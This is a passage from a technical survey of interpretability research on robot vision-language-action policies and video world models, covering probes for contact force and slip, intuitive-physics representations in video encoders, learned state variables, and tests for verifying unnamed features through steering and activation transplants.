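A better direction has to account for both steps by which an activation affects the mug. The policy's output layers turn the activation into a planned movement, and the movement then changes the mug's height. The action-dependent probe describes the second step. For the first, the researchers calculated how small changes in the activation alter the movement. Combining the two gave a direction that raised the white mug by 12.9 mm over the tested range, as much as the best direction they found by trying small changes in the simulator.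 The quantity being steered rose steadily with steering strength in 138 of 140 cases, although the researchers had chosen moments when the robot's movement could make a difference.

In a closed-loop test lasting 2.4 seconds, the hand ended 9 cm from the white mug when steered towards it, 11.8 cm away without steering and 20 cm away when steered in the opposite direction. The policy still approached the white mug first in every case. Some of Buurmeijer and colleagues' directions came from probes for commanded movements, which are closer to the policy's output than the height of a mug is. That may be why they worked without the extra calculation.

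### When contact begins

Jeong and colleagues motivate their method partly with contact forces, but they tested it only on positions and distances. Their proof also requires the physics to be *real-analytic*, which means roughly that a small piece of a curve determines the rest. Contact force is exactly zero until the finger touches the cup and positive afterwards. A real-analytic function can't have this shape, because if it is zero throughout a region, it is zero everywhere.

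Suppose a fingertip is *g* millimetres from a cup, the robot plans to advance it by *s* millimetres, and the cup pushes back with 1 newton per millimetre of squeeze. If the finger reaches the cup, the force in newtons is *s* − *g*, the dot product of (*g*, 1) and (−1, *s*). With a gap of 2 mm and an advance of 5 mm, a probe that computes this product predicts 3 newtons, which is correct. With an advance of 1 mm, the finger never reaches the cup, but the probe predicts −1 newton, as if the cup were pulling on the finger. Friction also changes abruptly when an object that was sticking to the finger starts to slide.

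A steep but smooth curve can approximate the jump and satisfy the condition. But the proof also limits how far ahead the probe can predict, and a steeper curve shortens that limit.

Action-dependent probes may still succeed around contact, because the proof's conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a probe to work. The mug task includes grasps and releases, and the fitted probe predicted the mugs' movements well. But its scores are averages over many moments, so they could be good even if the probe makes large errors just as a finger touches a mug.

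An engineer could handle the jump by training one probe to detect contact and another to predict force during contact. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a contact probe for MolmoBot. The researchers counted a moment as contact if any part of the gripper touched the object with nonzero force in the simulator, and they trained a linear classifier on activations at the prompt's words. The softplus function in *Can Visual World Models See Force?* is a simpler fix. It would turn the impossible prediction of −1 newton into about 0.3.

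### Encoders that receive touch

Force is much easier to probe for if the network receives touch readings, because the information is already in the input. The probe then tests how much of that information the network has kept and how usable its form is.

Han and colleagues trained their touch encoder on about 5,000 hours of recordings from sensor gloves and robot hands, without any labels for force. The encoder learned by predicting its own representation of sensor points that the researchers had hidden from it. They then froze it and trained probes for two robot hands, one of which used a sensor model that hadn't appeared in the encoder's training. These are the average errors:

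| Quantity | Familiar sensor | New sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Force at the fingertip | 0.81 N | 1.32 N |
| Centre of the contact | 0.12 mm | 0.16 mm |
| Share of the fingertip in contact | 0.66 percentage points | 0.43 percentage points |
| Force over the next four frames | 1.04 N | 1.45 N |

The results for the new sensor are impressive because the researchers did not change the encoder. An earlier touch model, FTP-1, had a force error of 3.72 newtons on that hand, even with an input stage trained for it. More training data also lowered the force error on the familiar sensor, which was still 1.68 newtons after 1,000 hours.

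To predict force over four frames (about 0.13 seconds), the probe also received the future positions of the finger joints, so it depended on the movement, as Jeong and colleagues' probe does. It predicted force from an encoder that had access to touch, whereas Jeong and colleagues didn't test force.

Researchers can also design a representation that describes force explicitly, so nobody has to search for it. In *Factorized Tactile Representation and Control for Sim-to-Real Manipulation*, Shang, Aumann and colleagues (2026) give a policy three separate descriptions of touch: where the contact is, how the force is distributed and how the contact is changing. They calculate the change by dividing the difference between two successive readings by their sum. If a reading rises from 10 to 15, the result is 5/25, or 0.2. A sensor that is twice as sensitive would go from 20 to 30 and give the same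 result, so differences in sensitivity cancel out. The system located contacts to within 1 mm, although its sensor points are about 6 mm apart, and on unfamiliar shapes its grip force differed from the target by 1.69 newtons on average. An engineer can switch off each description to see whether the policy needs it, but this tests only the three descriptions the designers chose.

### What a camera reveals about force

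Most robot policies have no touch sensors, and contact is harder to detect from images. In *CoTacWAM*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a single output layer to detect contact from either touch or a camera on the robot's wrist. It was right 99.91% of the time from touch and 92.65% from the camera. A predictor that used only how common contact was in the training data scored 81.37%, so the layer made about 60% fewer errors than that predictor when it used the camera.

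The camera was less useful for finer detail. It identified which of four categories of contact strength applied 79.23% of the time, compared with 93.33% for touch. Linear probes predicted a map of forces across the two finger pads with an average error of 0.374 from the camera and 0.156 from touch, on the researchers' scale. Always predicting the typical map for the task gave an error of 0.485. The camera results are probably better than they would be for an ordinary policy, because Jin, Ma and colleagues trained the camera branch to agree with the touch branch, and ordinary policies aren't trained that way.

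A rough estimate of touch can still be very useful. In *PredTac*, Fan and Guo (2026) trained a network to predict touch readings from camera images and the robot's joint state, then gave the predictions to a policy as an extra input. The policy attempted three tasks on a real robot, including plugging in a USB connector, 30 times each. It succeeded in 70.0% of trials, compared with 72.2% for a policy with real touch readings and 21.1% for one with only the current image and joint state.

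The vision-only policy's low score therefore doesn't show that the images lacked information about contact. The touch predictor also received only images and joint states, though it could use earlier frames and had been trained on real touch readings.

Fan and Guo also checked in simulation whether the policy used the predictions. Setting the current prediction to zero lowered success by 5 to 15 percentage points, depending on the task. In a valve-turning task, rearranging blocks of the predicted touch map without changing any values lowered success by 10.7 points, so the policy apparently relied on where the pressure was as well as how much there was.

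A touch predictor may learn little more than the usual force at each stage of a familiar task. Before the lift, it would have no basis for predicting different forces for a full cup and an identical-looking empty one. Fan and Guo say that tests under new conditions are still needed.

### Slip and other events the path doesn't show

Waypoints taken from the arm's path don't reveal a slip, and a representation of movement may retain little about force. Zheng, Zang and colleagues' *Interaction Latents as Actions for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) compressed short stretches of cucumber peeling into codes, with and without touch data, and trained linear probes on the codes. The error for a force-like measure, the total deformation of the fingertip pads, was 0.195 with touch and 3.548 without it. The version without touch kept slightly more information about the movement. Its training didn't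 reward it for keeping information about force, so the camera may have captured more about force than the codes retained.

Researchers can use force to define events that the path doesn't show. *FR-VLA* (2026) marks contact when the force at the robot's wrist departs from its recent no-contact level, and ignores brief fluctuations. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues' templates could be applied to these events just as well as to waypoints, and might then pick out features that change when a cup touches a table.

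Slip is harder to define by force alone. An object slips once it has used up this margin:

margin = (friction coefficient × grip force) − shear force

The slip margin is the friction coefficient times the grip force, minus the shear force. With a grip of 8 newtons and a shear force of 3, a dry cup with a friction coefficient of 0.5 has a margin of 1 newton, while a wet cup with a coefficient of 0.3 has a margin of −0.6 and slips. Perfect probes for grip and shear would give the same two readings for both cups just before the slip. To predict it, an engineer also needs a measure of friction, or a sensor that detects the small partial slips that come first. Because the margin depends on friction multiplied by grip, a linear probe can predict it in general only if the network has already computed something like that product. Han and colleagues' probing tasks didn't include slip.

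A policy can also use shear, or sideways force, without anyone measuring it. In *TacGooseBumps* (2026), Li, Yang and colleagues stuck a film of small rubber domes onto a touch sensor that detects only pressure perpendicular to its surface. Shear tilts the domes and changes the pattern of pressure underneath. The policy learned directly from these patterns and never received a shear force in newtons. This helped with tasks such as plugging in a USB connector, where the wrist camera's view is almost the same when the plug touches the faceplate, enters the socket and reaches the end.

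With the film, success rose from 15 to 19 of 20 trials for the USB connector and from 15 to 24 of 25 for a twist-in light bulb. The USB gain could easily be due to chance, but the light bulb gain is unlikely to be. USB policies that received only camera images did no better on average with the film on the gripper, so the extra friction of the rubber doesn't explain the gains.

### Quantities nobody measured

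Before probing that policy for shear, an engineer would have to suspect that shear mattered and install a second instrument to measure it in newtons. Every probe here also requires someone to choose a quantity and find a way to record it, and even then the probe needs controls.

In a fifth test of Han and colleagues' encoder, a probe used a short touch recording to find the video frame from the same moment. The correct frame was among its first five choices 72.6% of the time. Force and contact area might be enough to do this, or the encoder might represent something else about the interaction that Han and colleagues did not measure.

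One way to find out would be to remove everything the known quantities can predict and repeat the test. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports a similar subtraction for a named quantity, the direction from the robot's hand to an object. After the researchers removed what the positions of the hand and the object and the distance between them could predict linearly, a probe could still read part of the direction, with an R² of 0.3 to 0.5. If the touch encoder could still find the right video frame after such a subtraction, it would represent something researchers haven't measured, though they would still have to work out what.

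## How do video models represent intuitive physics?

Networks that learn from unlabelled video are a good place to look for quantities that nobody chose in advance. A network can fill in a missing part of a clip more easily if it represents where a ball is heading and that the ball still exists behind a screen. Psychologists call such expectations *intuitive physics* and disagree about how people form them. One theory is that the mind works like a video game's physics engine, storing a few variables for each object, such as position and velocity, and computing everything else from them. Another is that people use separate rules of thumb for different situations, which would help explain why so many students draw a curved path for a ball leaving a curved tube.

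*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of two kinds of video encoder, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. Both learn without words, by cutting a clip into small patches and filling in hidden ones. VideoMAE-v2 reconstructs the missing pixels. V-JEPA 2 predicts the activations that a second encoder, a slowly updated copy of the first, produces for the missing patches. *Rethinking JEPA* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a fixed second encoder trained on pixels, and the resulting models could also tell possible from impossible events, so the choice of second encoder may not matter much.

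### A jump a third of the way through

Joseph and colleagues' first test used matched pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible. The two differ only at a single break point where, for example, an object vanishes, a cube turns into a cone, or a moving object reverses its path. At every layer, the researchers averaged the activations over all patches and trained a linear probe to distinguish possible videos from impossible ones.

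In the early layers of V-JEPA 2, the probes did little better than guessing. About a third of the way through the encoder, accuracy jumped from around 50% to between 85% and 95% in all three sizes of the model. It peaked in the middle layers and then declined towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 model showed a similar jump, but the smaller ones didn't show it reliably.

Probes for detecting shuffled frames showed the same jump, but probes for counting objects, classifying photographs and recognising everyday actions did not. The jump therefore doesn't simply reflect the depth at which everything becomes readable. Joseph and colleagues conclude that something at this depth connects events over time.

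To find out which quantities become readable there, they simulated 392 clips of a single ball rolling without friction, in eight directions and at seven speeds. Linear probes could read speed from the earliest layers, but could read direction reliably only from the jump onward. Before the jump, information about direction is local, so a probe trained on one half of the frame fails on the other. After the jump, a probe can often read direction from a single patch, and one trained on half of the frame also works on the other half.

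### One quantity in dozens of dimensions

Near the end of this transition, most units in the feed-forward layers have a preferred direction, like the neurons Georgopoulos recorded in monkeys' motor cortex. These preferred directions cover the full circle, so the units form a ring-shaped population code for direction, but they don't form one for speed.

Moving the activation around the ring didn't change the direction the network represents, even though a ring needs only two dimensions. Joseph and colleagues therefore counted how many dimensions carry information about direction. They trained a probe, removed the part of the activations it used, and repeated this on the rest until the probes failed. This took 15 to 20 rounds for the difference between possible and impossible videos, and 40 to 50 for direction, rising to 80 near the output.

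They then tried to steer the model so that clips of balls moving in all eight directions would read as 90-degree motion. They checked the result with a separate probe that they had not used for steering. Without steering, this probe's readings were an average of 82.9 degrees from the target. Steering with one to five probes left an error above 50 degrees, while steering with 20 reduced it to 11.9 degrees. By contrast, researchers can often steer a language model along a single direction in its activations.

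These counts may exaggerate how many dimensions the code needs. Suppose one coordinate holds a signal plus noise, *s* + *n*, and another holds only the noise, *n*. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first. Removing that combination leaves the sum of the two coordinates, *s* + 2*n*, which still contains the signal, so a second probe also succeeds. The count is then two, although only one coordinate contains the signal.

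The steering result has a similar weakness, because the researchers moved the activations only along directions that the probes used. A simpler edit would add the difference between the average activations for two directions of motion. Since there are eight directions of motion, these differences span at most seven dimensions. The separate probe was linear, so this edit should move its average reading from one direction of motion to the other. The experiments show that information about the direction of motion is spread widely and that no single probe's direction controls it, but not that every successful edit has to change dozens of dimensions. The researchers also measured success only by a probe's reading, so we don't know whether V-JEPA 2 would predict a different future for the ball.

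### Is there a physics engine inside?

Joseph and colleagues' results count against the idea that V-JEPA 2 contains a physics engine with one variable per textbook quantity. Speed is readable before direction in V-JEPA 2, but such an engine would probably store a ball's velocity as two components, one across the image and one up it, and would need both to compute speed. V-JEPA 2 also repeats direction in patches all over the frame, whereas the engine would keep each object's velocity in one place.

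An engine would also use the same velocity for other purposes, such as judging whether an event is possible. The researchers therefore compared the dimensions that carry the direction of motion with those that separate possible from impossible videos. The two sets are nearly perpendicular, with average angles of about 69 to 75 degrees in the middle layers. At layer 8 of the smallest V-JEPA 2, the direction probes spanned 136 of 1,024 dimensions, so by chance they would contain 13.3% of any unrelated dimension. They contained 12.9% of the plausibility dimensions, so the two sets overlap no more than unrelated ones would.

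This doesn't rule out reuse of a shared variable, although Joseph and colleagues say it does. Suppose a ball passes behind a screen. Let *a* be +1 if the ball was moving right beforehand and −1 if it was moving left, and let *b* be the same for its motion afterwards. If nothing behind the screen could turn the ball round, the event is possible only when *ab* = 1. A network could compute *ab* from the two directions and store *a*, *b* and *ab* along perpendicular axes. A plausibility probe would then use only the *ab* axis and not overlap with the direction probes, even though the network had used direction to judge plausibility.

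An intervention provides better evidence. At the depth of the jump, some attention heads read mainly from patches nearby in space and time. The researchers blocked attention over short distances in these layers and repeated their tests:

| Blocked attention | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible | Classifying photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within three time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
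| Within three patches and one time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

In the second row, direction is still fairly readable, but the plausibility probe is close to chance. In the third, direction is almost unreadable, but the probe does better than chance. So readable direction isn't enough to judge plausibility, and plausibility can be judged to some extent without it. However, the two tests used different videos, so we can't tell how readable direction was in the clips that the plausibility probe judged.

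The researchers also argue that because acceleration can be decoded from early layers, V-JEPA 2 doesn't derive it from velocity. Their clips can't show this, because a probe could decode acceleration from the distance travelled alone. Every accelerating ball started at rest and every clip lasted two thirds of a second, so a ball accelerating at 2 m/s² travelled about 0.4 metres and one accelerating at 10 m/s² about 2.2 metres.

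The results make it unlikely that these encoders contain a physics engine with one variable per quantity. But a network could do the same calculations with a distributed code that spreads each quantity across many units. Joseph and colleagues didn't test contact or force. They also analysed only encoders, so the part of V-JEPA 2 that makes predictions and models that generate video might organise physics differently.

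### Where other video studies disagree

*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) reports that one direction in activation space is enough to control how a small, 12-layer version of VideoMAE judges plausibility. Alam trained a linear probe to recognise impossible videos, scaled its weights to length one to get the concept activation vector *v*, and added α*v* to the activations at layer 5. The probe then classed all 72 test videos as impossible when α = 5 and as possible when α = −5.

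This had to happen, because Alam measured the effect with the same probe. Its score changes from *w* · *h* to

*w* · (*h* + α*v*) = *w* · *h* + α‖*w*‖

so a large enough α produces either answer, whatever the video shows. Adding the vector at layers 6 to 11 had no effect, and Alam concludes that the physics representation sits at layer 5 or earlier. But the probe reads layer 5, and changes in later layers can't reach it. The experiment does show that an edit made as early as layer 0 can survive until layer 5.

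Alam's probes also show no jump in accuracy, which was 69.8% at layer 0 and 70.1% at layer 5, the best layer. That fits with Joseph and colleagues finding no reliable jump in small VideoMAE-v2 models, but it is poor evidence for a special zone. Alam found that two or three dimensions accounted for most of the plausibility signal, far fewer than Joseph and colleagues' 15 to 20. This difference may be due more to the probes than to the models, because a probe that starts at 70% accuracy will probably fall to chance after losing fewer dimensions than one that starts at 90%.

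A broader comparison suggests that results depend heavily on how researchers probe. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, compared V-JEPA and VideoMAE models with LTX-Video, which generates video by removing noise step by step. They used two sets of videos. In IntPhys2, a scene has two possible and two impossible clips, and a probe gets credit only if it rates both possible clips above both impossible ones. Random scores achieve this one time in six. In Minimal Video Pairs (MVP), a probe has to classify both videos in a similar-looking pair correctly. Besides linear probes, the researchers trained small attention networks that read the patches without averaging them first. These are the results at the best layer:

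| Model | IntPhys2, linear | IntPhys2, attention | MVP, linear | MVP, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 94.4% |
| VideoMAE | 31.4% | 73.9% | 35.8% | 91.9% |
| LTX-Video | 49.7% | 48.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% |

No training method was best on both sets. With attention probes, VideoMAE scored highest on IntPhys2, and the original V-JEPA scored highest on MVP, at 95.0%. Like Joseph and colleagues, Punzo and colleagues found that early layers reveal the least about plausibility. Punzo's team measured only four depths per model, too few to confirm or refute a sudden jump. But several of the team's best results for V-JEPA 2 came from its final layer, where Joseph and colleagues would have expected a decline.

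The large gap between linear and attention probes on MVP is a reason to be cautious about both. A linear probe can miss information that the encoder contains, while an attention probe may work out part of the answer itself. When Punzo and colleagues randomised the training labels, the attention probes fell to around chance, so they weren't just memorising the benchmark. But this control doesn't show whether the encoder or the probe worked out the physics.

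Success doesn't always depend on following events in order, either. Shuffling the frames of the IntPhys2 clips did not change the scores of the linear and attention probes for V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of the model, though shuffling lowered every score on MVP. Some of the apparent intuitive physics on IntPhys2 may therefore come from detecting an odd frame.

In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) tried to give V-JEPA 2 a vocabulary by adding a small network that learned eight symbols. Each symbol was a point in a compressed version of the activation space, and the network assigned every patch to the nearest one. The symbols had no names, and training used no labels. The same symbol was the most common in all five kinds of action Liu compared, which included archery, bowling and marching. It made up almost all of the assignments for archery and about 70% for marching, where two other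 symbols made up the rest.

Liu suggests that V-JEPA 2 represents the physics that all actions share and represents differences between them as matters of degree. A graded representation would fit Joseph and colleagues' ring, which has no natural breaks. But eight symbols may be too few, and Liu acknowledges that dividing a smooth space into symbols can create clusters that weren't there. The study used 48 videos, at most ten per action. Archery and bowling differed in that about 10% of bowling videos, or roughly one video, received another symbol. The significance tests treated the 1,568 patches of each video as independent, and the actions also differed in setting, so the study can't tie any symbol to a physical quantity.

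### Counting variables before naming them

All the probes in these studies started from a named quantity or judgement. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) instead asked how many variables a moving system has, without naming them first. These *state variables* are the smallest set of variables that completely describes the system. A pendulum has two, usually its angle and angular velocity, although a small colour image of it contains 49,152 numbers.

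Their method first trains a network to predict the next two frames of a video from the previous two, since a single frame doesn't show velocity. The network represents each moment of the video as a point in a space with far fewer dimensions than the image. If the system in the video has only two state variables, these points lie on a surface, however many dimensions the space has.

The researchers estimate the dimension of that surface from the distances between neighbouring points. Doubling the radius of a neighbourhood roughly doubles the number of points in it on a line, quadruples it on a flat surface, and multiplies it by 2*ᵈ* in *d* dimensions. A second network then compresses each point into exactly *d* numbers, the learned state variables, and learns to rebuild the point from them.

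The state of a double pendulum, in which a second arm hangs from the first, consists of two angles and two angular velocities, and the method correctly found four variables. It also found the correct number, six, for a version with an elastic arm, where stretching adds a length and its rate of change. Chen and colleagues describe the method as needing no prior knowledge of the physics, but they rounded each estimate to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs. That rule doesn't work for every system. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024), a later study of the same problem, includes the flow behind a cylinder, which has three variables.

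The four learned variables weren't simply the two angles and two angular velocities, so Chen and colleagues had to train another small network on labelled examples to convert them into those quantities. This network recovered each angle to within about 10 degrees and the angular velocities to within 88 and 127 degrees per second. The errors were mostly much larger with four numbers that a standard linear method extracted from the first network instead.

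The variables were useful even without a translation. When a network predicts far into the future by using its own predicted frames as input, the images soon blur or vanish. Passing each prediction through the learned variables kept the image of the pendulum intact for longer, but made predictions from one frame to the next somewhat less accurate.

Chen and colleagues also applied the method to flames, a lava lamp and an inflatable dancing figure. They had no agreed list of variables for these systems to check the count against, and they left it to future work to translate the learned variables into physics people can interpret.

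### Perfect orbits, wrong forces

A network can also predict motion extremely well without making the textbook variables easy to use. Kepler predicted planets' orbits from geometric patterns, but Newton's laws also explained the orbits and applied to new problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits had also learned laws like Newton's. They trained it on planet positions from 10 million simulated sequences until its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

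They then tested how the model generalised to new tasks from limited data. In 100 small artificial tasks, the right answer was a linear combination of the masses and the relative positions and velocities, which together make up the Newtonian state. A model that relied on this state should give similar answers for orbits in similar states. The transformer often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for different ones.

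For a more direct test, Vafa and colleagues trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this is

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and *r* is the distance between them. A program then searched for a formula that matched the model's predicted forces. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

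The comparison is partly unfair because the comparison model was given the planet's mass, while the transformer saw only positions, which contain almost no information about that mass. Gravity pulls a heavier planet harder, but a heavier planet also takes more force to move, so its mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun. Even so, a transformer that relied on Newton's law could have predicted a force that falls with the square of the distance. None of the five formulas has that form, so the experiment remains good evidence that the transformer didn't generalise in a Newtonian way.

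### When a textbook name misleads

The orbit model may still have the right variables, because there is more than one right set. A physicist can describe an orbit by the planet's position and velocity, or by the size, shape and orientation of its ellipse and the planet's place on it. Anyone who knows the sun's mass can convert either description into the other. A network that used the ellipse would predict orbits well, but it would need extra steps to calculate distance and force. It would also be at a disadvantage in Vafa and colleagues' 100 tasks, because a linear combination of positions and velocities isn't linear in the ellipse's variables.

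The double pendulum has the same ambiguity. If the first arm hangs at 30 degrees from the vertical and the second at 50, we can write the angles as (30, 50), or as (30, 20) if we measure the second angle from the first arm. A researcher who looks for a feature equal to 50 could fail to find one in a network that uses the second convention, even though the network has the same information. Chen and colleagues suggest kinetic and potential energy as another pair of variables for a single pendulum. These don't fully specify its state, because they are the same whether the pendulum is on the left or the right.

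A linear probe can undo a remix that only adds and subtracts, like the one for the second arm's angle, but not every remix is so simple. Suppose a network represents a pendulum's angle θ and angular velocity ω, in suitable units, by two numbers:

*p* = θ and *q* = ω + θ³

Since ω = *q* − *p*³, *p* and *q* contain exactly the same information as the textbook pair, θ and ω. But no linear probe can compute *p*³, so velocity would seem poorly represented at large angles. For small swings, θ³ would be tiny, and a researcher would confidently label *q* "velocity". The label would fail for larger swings, much as "slip" fails for a feature that tracks vibration.

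Even the label "angle" for *p* would mislead, though *p* equals the angle exactly. If θ = 0 and ω = 2, then *p* = 0 and *q* = 2. An engineer who wants to change only the angle raises *p* to 1 and leaves *q* at 2. The new state has θ = 1, but ω = 2 − 1³ = 1, so the edit has also halved the velocity. The effect of changing a variable depends on which other variables stay fixed, and the variable's name doesn't indicate which ones do.

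Vafa and colleagues point to a real example in networks that play the board game Othello. Earlier researchers described the board either by the colour of each piece or by whether it belonged to the player about to move. Linear probes gave different results for the two descriptions, even though anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other.

Some properties of a system don't depend on how it is described. One is the number of state variables, so Chen and colleagues could estimate it without naming the variables. Another is whether two situations are in the same state, which Vafa and colleagues use to test models of Othello. Researchers can also choose a description for convenience. In *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, variables learned without constraints gave a highly disorganised picture of how each system changes. Training that favoured smoothness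 gave variables that followed smoother paths and were easier to analyse, even if they don't appear in any textbook.

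## How can an unnamed feature be verified?

To verify an unnamed feature, such as one of the four numbers that Chen and colleagues extracted from videos of a double pendulum, researchers have to check when it is active and what happens when someone changes it. If the feature had a textbook name, they would at least know what to measure, but they would still need the same evidence because a label is only a guess about what the feature represents.

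Suppose an engineer finds a feature that is active whenever a robot arm is about to pick up a cup, and labels it "pick up the cup". In every recording, the cup stood 40 cm in front of the robot, so the feature may represent either the cup or that location. The engineer can tell which only by moving the cup, but the most common tests leave it in the same place.

### Predicting new episodes

In the weakest test, the engineer describes when the feature is active and checks the description on new episodes. The description can be a graph, such as a plot of the feature's strength against the distance between gripper and cup. The engineer has to hold out whole episodes rather than single frames, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

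Ahmed and colleagues let a feature keep its name only if it met set conditions. The named concept must be true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active, and the feature must be active at least 5% of the time when the concept is true. The feature must also be active at least 50 times, across five or more held-out episodes, with no more than half of those times in one episode. In OpenVLA, 15 to 31 features for coming movements kept their names in each suite, as did 13 to 28 for states such as a grasp. No single neurons, random directions or features matched with shuffled labels kept a name.

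The 5% condition is lenient, because a feature can be inactive at 19 out of 20 moments of grasping and still count as a grasp feature. The cup feature would also pass if the cup is in its usual place in the held-out episodes.

### Could the probe have learned the answer itself?

A probe may learn an ability during training that the network lacks. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in language models, the *control task*. They gave every word an arbitrary label, the same each time the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict it. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that succeeds must have memorised which word has which label. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

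A robot version could use ten cups of different colours and weights. Suppose a probe predicts the weights in held-out episodes with an R² of 0.90. An engineer then gives each cup a fixed random number in place of its weight and trains a new probe to predict those numbers. If the new probe reaches 0.85, the selectivity is only 0.05, and the original probe was probably identifying each cup and mapping it to a memorised weight. Shuffling the weights from moment to moment wouldn't reveal this, because even a probe that identified every cup would then fail.

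An untrained network is another control, as in Ye and colleagues' test on text. Ahmed and colleagues trained the same probes on an untrained copy of the π0.5 policy that ran their real robot arm. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random moment when the concept is true above a random moment when it is false. Guessing gives 0.5. In the action expert, the median AUROC was at least 0.997 for the trained policy and 0.51 for the untrained copy. In the backbone, it was 0.998 for the trained policy and 0.87 for the untrained copy. The untrained backbone still receives the camera image and joint readings, and a probe can infer a lot from those.

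The cup feature would also pass these controls, because the policy learned something in training that coincides with picking up the cup. Neither control can show whether the policy learned the cup or the place.

### Turning a feature up and down

Researchers have to change a feature to find out whether the policy uses it. Suppressing the feature is weak evidence on its own, because almost any damage to the network lowers the success rate. A better test is to change the feature by several amounts and measure the effect in centimetres, newtons or seconds. If the arm moves 2 cm further at one strength and 4 cm further at twice that strength, damage is an unlikely explanation.

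Ahmed and colleagues held features at 1.5 times their highest recorded value. In OpenVLA, the features that successfully steered the arm in a given direction moved it 5 to 22 cm that way within 20 steps. This shows a large physical effect, but at only one strength.

In the same test on π0.5, one feature was active before movements in the +x direction, but amplifying it lowered the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. Amplifying random features gave 48%. The researchers then calculated which change in the activation would increase +x movement most. Every feature they tested that predicted the movement pointed slightly in the opposite direction to that change, and so did their probes. A feature can therefore reliably predict a movement and still reduce it when amplified, just as Jeong and colleagues' mugs sank when the reading of their height went up. Neither a feature's name nor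 a graph based on prediction shows whether amplifying the feature will increase or decrease the movement.

Any large edit may disturb a policy, so researchers also compare an edit to the feature with random edits of the same size. Random edits are a weak control because in a space of 1,024 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given direction is typically about 0.03, so a random edit barely affects most of the directions a network relies on. Editing other features at equal strength is a stricter control. It matters because Jin and colleagues found that editing a randomly chosen feature raised a bowl almost as far as editing the one they had selected. On the twelve movement concepts where Ahmed and colleagues succeeded, neither kind of control raised the share of matching steps by more than 8 percentage points.

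If the edit goes through an autoencoder, the policy also has to work on the autoencoder's unedited copy. Grant, Zhao and Wang report an extreme failure in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. The action expert of π0.5 plans 50 movements at once, each at its own position, and the researchers trained an autoencoder on the average of all 50. Its copies kept over 95% of the variance, but the policy's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3% when it ran on them. With an autoencoder that kept the positions separate, the policy still succeeded 81.3% of the time.

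Averaging gives every position of the plan the same activation. If a coordinate is −1 while the gripper opens and +1 while it closes, and each takes half of the plan, the average is 0 and the policy loses the distinction between opening and closing. The 95% score appears to refer to the average that the autoencoder learned to copy. If so, it doesn't measure the information lost in averaging.

The result also depends on how the researchers put the copy back. These figures come from replacing the activation entirely. When they instead kept the original activation and added only the change, success with averaged autoencoders rose from 2% to 82% on the policy GR00T N1.5 and from 3.3% to 100% on the policy X-VLA. They didn't try this on π0.5.

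### Does the feature return in another training run?

An autoencoder's features depend partly on the random numbers used to start its training. When Ahmed and colleagues trained two autoencoders for OpenVLA from different random starts, 81% to 83% of the named features appeared in both, and 73% had the same name. Jin and colleagues had recovered at most two of their top five features. Ahmed and colleagues counted only named features, so their result may not hold for unnamed ones.

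Retraining the policy itself would be a stricter test, but it takes far more compute. Grant and colleagues did a partial version by fine-tuning π0.5 on 168, 512 and 1,693 episodes and repeating their main experiment on each version. The results were nearly the same, but they used one random seed throughout. A feature that appears in every run can still have the wrong label. For example, if the cup never moves in the recordings, the cup and its location can't be told apart in any run.

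### Playing back one task during another

In their main experiment, Grant and colleagues transplanted whole activations between tasks. On π0.5 it went as follows:

1. The policy successfully performs task A, and the researchers record the activations at the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, at all 50 positions of the plan.
2. The policy then faces a different scene with the instruction for task B. At every step, the researchers overwrite the activations at those layers with the recorded ones.
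3. They check whether the movement is more like task A or task B.

If the recorded activations represented a goal such as "pick up the object", the arm might carry out that goal in the new scene. If they represented a path, the arm would follow the path from task A, whatever was in front of it.

To compare the movements, the researchers calculate at each step

Δ = cos(*a*, *a*ᴬ) − cos(*a*, *a*ᴮ)

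where *a* is the movement after the transplant, and *a*ᴬ and *a*ᴮ are the movements from normal rollouts of the two tasks. The cosine is 1 for movements in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. If *a* has a cosine of 0.7 with task A and 0.3 with task B, Δ is 0.4 and the step counts for task A. Steps with Δ between −0.05 and 0.05 fall in the *tie band*, and the researchers leave them out. The *override rate* is the share of the remaining steps that count for task A.

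The tie band can make a large difference. If 39 steps out of 100 favour task A, one favours task B and 60 are ties, the override rate is 39/40, or 97.5%, though fewer than half of the steps clearly followed task A. The researchers therefore also report a rate over all steps, which counts any Δ above zero for task A:

| Policy | Episodes | Override rate | With ties included |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
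| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% |

For X-VLA and GR00T, the last column also uses a different measure (the velocity of the robot's hand) and somewhat fewer episodes, so GR00T's drop from 57.0% to 6.7% is not due to ties alone.

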